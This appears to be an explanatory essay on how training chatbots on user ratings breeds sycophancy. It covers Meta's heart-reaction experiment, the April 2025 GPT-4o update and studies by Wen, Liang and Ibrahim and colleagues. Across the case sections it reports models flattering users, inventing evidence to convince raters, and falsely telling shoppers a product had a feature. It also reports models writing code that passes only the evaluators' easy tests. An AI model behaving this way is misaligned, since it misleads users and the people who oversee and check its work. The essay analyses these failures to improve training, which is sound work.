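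The separate reward has to be larger than the bias. If the reward were 0.1, the agreeable answer would keep an advantage of 0.1, and training at the smallest penalty would still raise its share to 45%. The developer also needs a way to tell which answer is correct. Real training normally stops before reaching the mathematical optimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

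### Heart reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues trained assistants on the hearts that users of Meta's AI chatbot give to its messages. Users give a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, by holding down a message, and they do this for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million messages, a tenth of which had received one.

They then made three versions of a Llama model. All three were trained with a helpfulness reward model, based on paid annotators' comparisons, and a safety reward model. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Meta randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

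| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is real but small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. With either version, more than 99.8% of messages got no heart, and the test can't show whether the people who read those messages were better served.

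Training amplified a small bias toward goodbyes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The goodbyes themselves probably didn't please anyone, but the reward model learned to associate them with hearts, and training made goodbyes almost four times as common. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye again and again to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many messages with an offer such as "How can I help you further?"

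Han and colleagues could see this flaw by reading a few conversations, but factual errors would be harder to spot. Users had given hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, but the heart model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone. After training on it, the assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the largest gains in hearts came in role play, relationship support and companionship.

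Han and colleagues didn't report a separate measure of accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that answers became less accurate. They describe the fall in helpfulness as 16%, but percentages of a Bradley–Terry score mean little, since adding 10 to every score would change the percentage but not the predicted preferences. The gap of 0.25 is more informative, because it implies that annotators would choose the original version's answer over the heavily trained one's about 56% of the time. This loss is modest, and it reflects what annotators liked, which may differ from what was correct.

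The helpfulness reward might have done more to prevent the goodbyes if it had applied to the same answers as the reward for hearts. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so only the penalty for drifting discouraged goodbyes on the prompts used for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, so that an ill-timed goodbye would receive no reward.

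The version with a weight of 0.1 best supports using ratings this way. It earned more hearts, lost little helpfulness and didn't repeatedly say goodbye. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be active in their second week, although people who enjoy chatbots may do more of both.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had a more public failure with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the service, over 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

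In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the training in more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including some to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

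Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

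Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the model. Since the new training also used thumbs ratings, a rise in thumbs-up during the trial would mainly have shown that the training worked as designed, and would have been poor evidence that the model had improved. Similarly, Han and colleagues at Meta propose screening new models with the heart model, whose predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in hearts across ten earlier versions. They rightly say that this screening also needs separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

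It is less certain that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem. OpenAI established that the update was sycophantic, that it included the new signal, and that the tests didn't catch the fault. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and it believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither account reports a comparison with the same model trained without the ratings, which would have been the obvious way to test whether they were responsible.

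The numerical example shows that OpenAI's explanation is plausible. In that example, a reward of 0.3 for correctness outweighed a bias of 0.2 towards agreement, and strong training left only 1.5% of answers agreeing with the user's mistake. If the developer adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that favour agreement by another 0.15, the combined bias of 0.35 slightly outweighs the unchanged reward for correctness. The same training then leaves 23% of answers agreeing with the mistake. As in the Canadian tax agency's evaluation scheme, the result depends on the weights.

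On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. The last promise matters most because it would have changed the April release decision.

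OpenAI had also promised in its first account to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This should help with flattery that people tire of after a week, but it won't help with mistakes they never discover.

Sycophancy was still common a year later, as Naveed and Fain's tests of GPT-5.4-mini showed. Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts and found that AI models were, on average, 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The 49% is a difference in behaviour, not a rate of error, because human advisers can also be too agreeable or too harsh. Participants preferred the sycophantic models even when these gave them bad advice. These findings suggest that a developer who trains on such preferences without offsetting them will get more sycophancy.

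### Raters who try to judge correctness

Early work gave some reason to doubt that developers could solve this problem just by asking raters whether an answer is correct instead of whether they like it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models could learn to manipulate and deceive to get positive feedback. But simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, and when Sharma and colleagues tested whether models could mislead people, they had told the model to be deceptive.

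*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a short program.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they lacked enough human ratings, so they imitated how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of an average of 34 available tests.

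The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

| Measure | Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Reading, trained on judgments of arguments | Programming |
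|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers that people judged correct | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| People's judgments that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +18.3 points |

(The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

The models' real accuracy barely changed, but more people believed them. In the middle column, people choosing between two options did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. The trained models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a false conclusion. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set.

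This is worse than the usual problem with satisfaction ratings, because the evaluators were trying to judge correctness rather than pleasantness and had a financial incentive to get it right. In the earlier weights model, they gave all their weight to correctness, but they still couldn't assess it well enough.

Three minutes was too short for most people to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and would take about a quarter of an hour. The evaluators therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and people with more time would surely have caught more mistakes. But the time limit applied only to this final test. The people whose judgments trained the model in the middle column had no time limit, and that model still became more misleading. Many ordinary users also spend less than three minutes checking a chatbot's answer, often without the source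 in front of them.

A better reason for caution is that the models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, and training barely improved their accuracy. A more capable model might more easily get approval by being right, but it might also write more convincing arguments when it is wrong. This experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

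Raters could also judge an answer after seeing its consequences. Liang and colleagues compared such ratings with immediate ones in probably the most direct test of whether immediate satisfaction reflects real benefit.

They trained chatbots to advise shoppers. In a typical case, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and can choose among three, preferably the cheapest that qualifies. Only the chatbot can see the features. The researchers measured the benefit to the shopper as follows:

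- 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- −1 if the shopper buys a product without the required feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product has the feature

So a shopper who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 gets a benefit of 0.77.

One group of chatbots learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the shopper had found out whether the purchase had the required feature. During training, another language model played the shopper, gave the ratings and simulated the outcome.

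When chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the benefit to simulated customers fell. One chatbot ended up with mostly five-star ratings and an average benefit of −0.71. Since −1 is the worst possible result, at least 71% of its customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended the cheapest television and said it was 8K, although the information it had didn't specify the resolution. The rating scale defined five stars as including accurate information, so customers who gave five stars presumably believed what the chatbot told them.

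Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots, each on 100 real people. Participants talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
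|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, the two chatbots' ratings were nearly the same, so a company that relied on end-of-chat surveys would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Once buyers knew what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating fell by more than a point.

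The second ratings also show that people cared about correctness. The same people rated the same conversation, and the main change was how much they could see. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited, but for the other chatbot they did. So the training affected how informative the ratings were, as well as how good the advice was.

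Both chatbots learned from simulated shoppers, which is a problem if the simulations were unrealistic. To check, the researchers asked 30 people to compare two shops' chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The simulated shopper agreed with the majority all ten times, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the test was small. If the true rate of agreement were 75%, ten out of ten would still happen about once in 18 attempts. Comparing the simulated shopper with the majority also doesn't show how much people disagreed with each other.

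The shopping task was also unusually favourable to a dishonest chatbot, because participants had to get every detail from it. Real customers can often read a product page, and they are spending their own money. Participants were more like taxpayers asking about an unfamiliar rule than people buying a television, so the results may apply better to advice than to shopping. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

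Users who rate a chatbot after seeing the outcome can still miss its errors. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on such ratings recommended one for $950 and claimed that no other option qualified, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer could confirm that the racks were adjustable and would have been satisfied, not knowing about the cheaper machine. Liang and colleagues also tried telling simulated raters about all the options, which brought the ratings closer to the real benefit to users.

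Developers could apply the idea by waiting for the real outcome or by simulating it. Waiting is practical for advice about a television but slow for tax advice, and Han and colleagues warn that reward models have trouble predicting very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcome instead. A simulation may be wrong, but if it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, the chatbot can't improve its rating by misleading the rater about the outcome. The method still worked when a small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, although the average benefit was 0.12 instead of 0.18. It's harder to see how simulation would work for a tax question, because it can only predict the tax office's decision correctly if it already includes the rule.

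### Training a model to be warm

Training on user ratings can also affect correctness by changing a model's manner. If ratings favour warmth, developers will tend to get warmer models, as Meta did. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether warmth itself makes models less accurate.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and models of various sizes from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, to imitate the warmer answers. They did not use ratings in the training. They tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

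The paper's abstract gives increases in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increases in its main results are smaller:

| Question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 7.4 points |
| The user mentions being sad | 11.9 points |
| The user states a wrong belief | 11 points |
| The user states a wrong belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 points |

These increases are still large, because the original models were wrong on only 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The last row applies to the woman with her father's flat if she mentions both her grief and her belief that inherited property is exempt.

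Ibrahim and colleagues considered whether the training had just damaged the models. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them. The warm models' answers were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in errors. For the best check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warmth therefore probably caused the errors, although the warm and cold answers may also have differed in other ways.

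The Illinois librarians whom students liked better tended to be more accurate. This doesn't contradict the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, because the librarian study compared different people, while they changed the manner of models whose knowledge stayed much the same. They suggest that their results may be partly due to human writing, because people often soften the truth to be kind. Another possible reason is that earlier raters had rewarded warmth over correctness when the two conflicted.

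The main weakness of this evidence is that companies may train warmth more carefully than the study did. Rewarding both warmth and accuracy, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, might avoid the loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues propose both methods and don't claim that all warmth training has the same effect. Instructing a model to be warm caused smaller and less consistent losses than training did. Still, many smaller companion chatbot companies probably use simple training like the study's, and standard tests wouldn't detect the loss.

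### Rewards for answers that someone has checked

The most reliable remedy is to reward correctness by a standard that doesn't depend on the user. OpenAI considers correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among many other factors, when choosing reward signals. For some tasks, software can check correctness by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution or by running a program's tests. The assistant then gets no extra reward for sounding confident.

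Automatic checks can mislead in much the same way as ratings when they examine only part of the answer. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing two easy tests, and it learned to write programs that passed easy tests. If the reward had required passing all the tests, a program that failed most of them would have received no reward.

Experts can check answers that software can't, but they are slow and expensive. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from three to five people with no time limit, which would cost far too much for millions of answers. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o by using it, without formal measurement. Their judgment was probably a better safeguard than a thousand more thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would have been, but only if the company was willing to delay a release because of it.

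For advice, developers could borrow the unobtrusive test by writing tax or benefits questions with known answers, phrasing them as ordinary users would, and rewarding the assistant for correct answers. Some of the imaginary users should be upset, and some should be confidently mistaken. Exam-style questions alone wouldn't be enough. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept most of their scores on standard tests but made more mistakes with sad users, and the four versions in Naveed and Fain's study differed little until somebody argued with them. An assistant rewarded for accuracy only on plainly worded questions could answer those correctly and still wrongly tell a grieving woman that her father's flat is exempt from tax.
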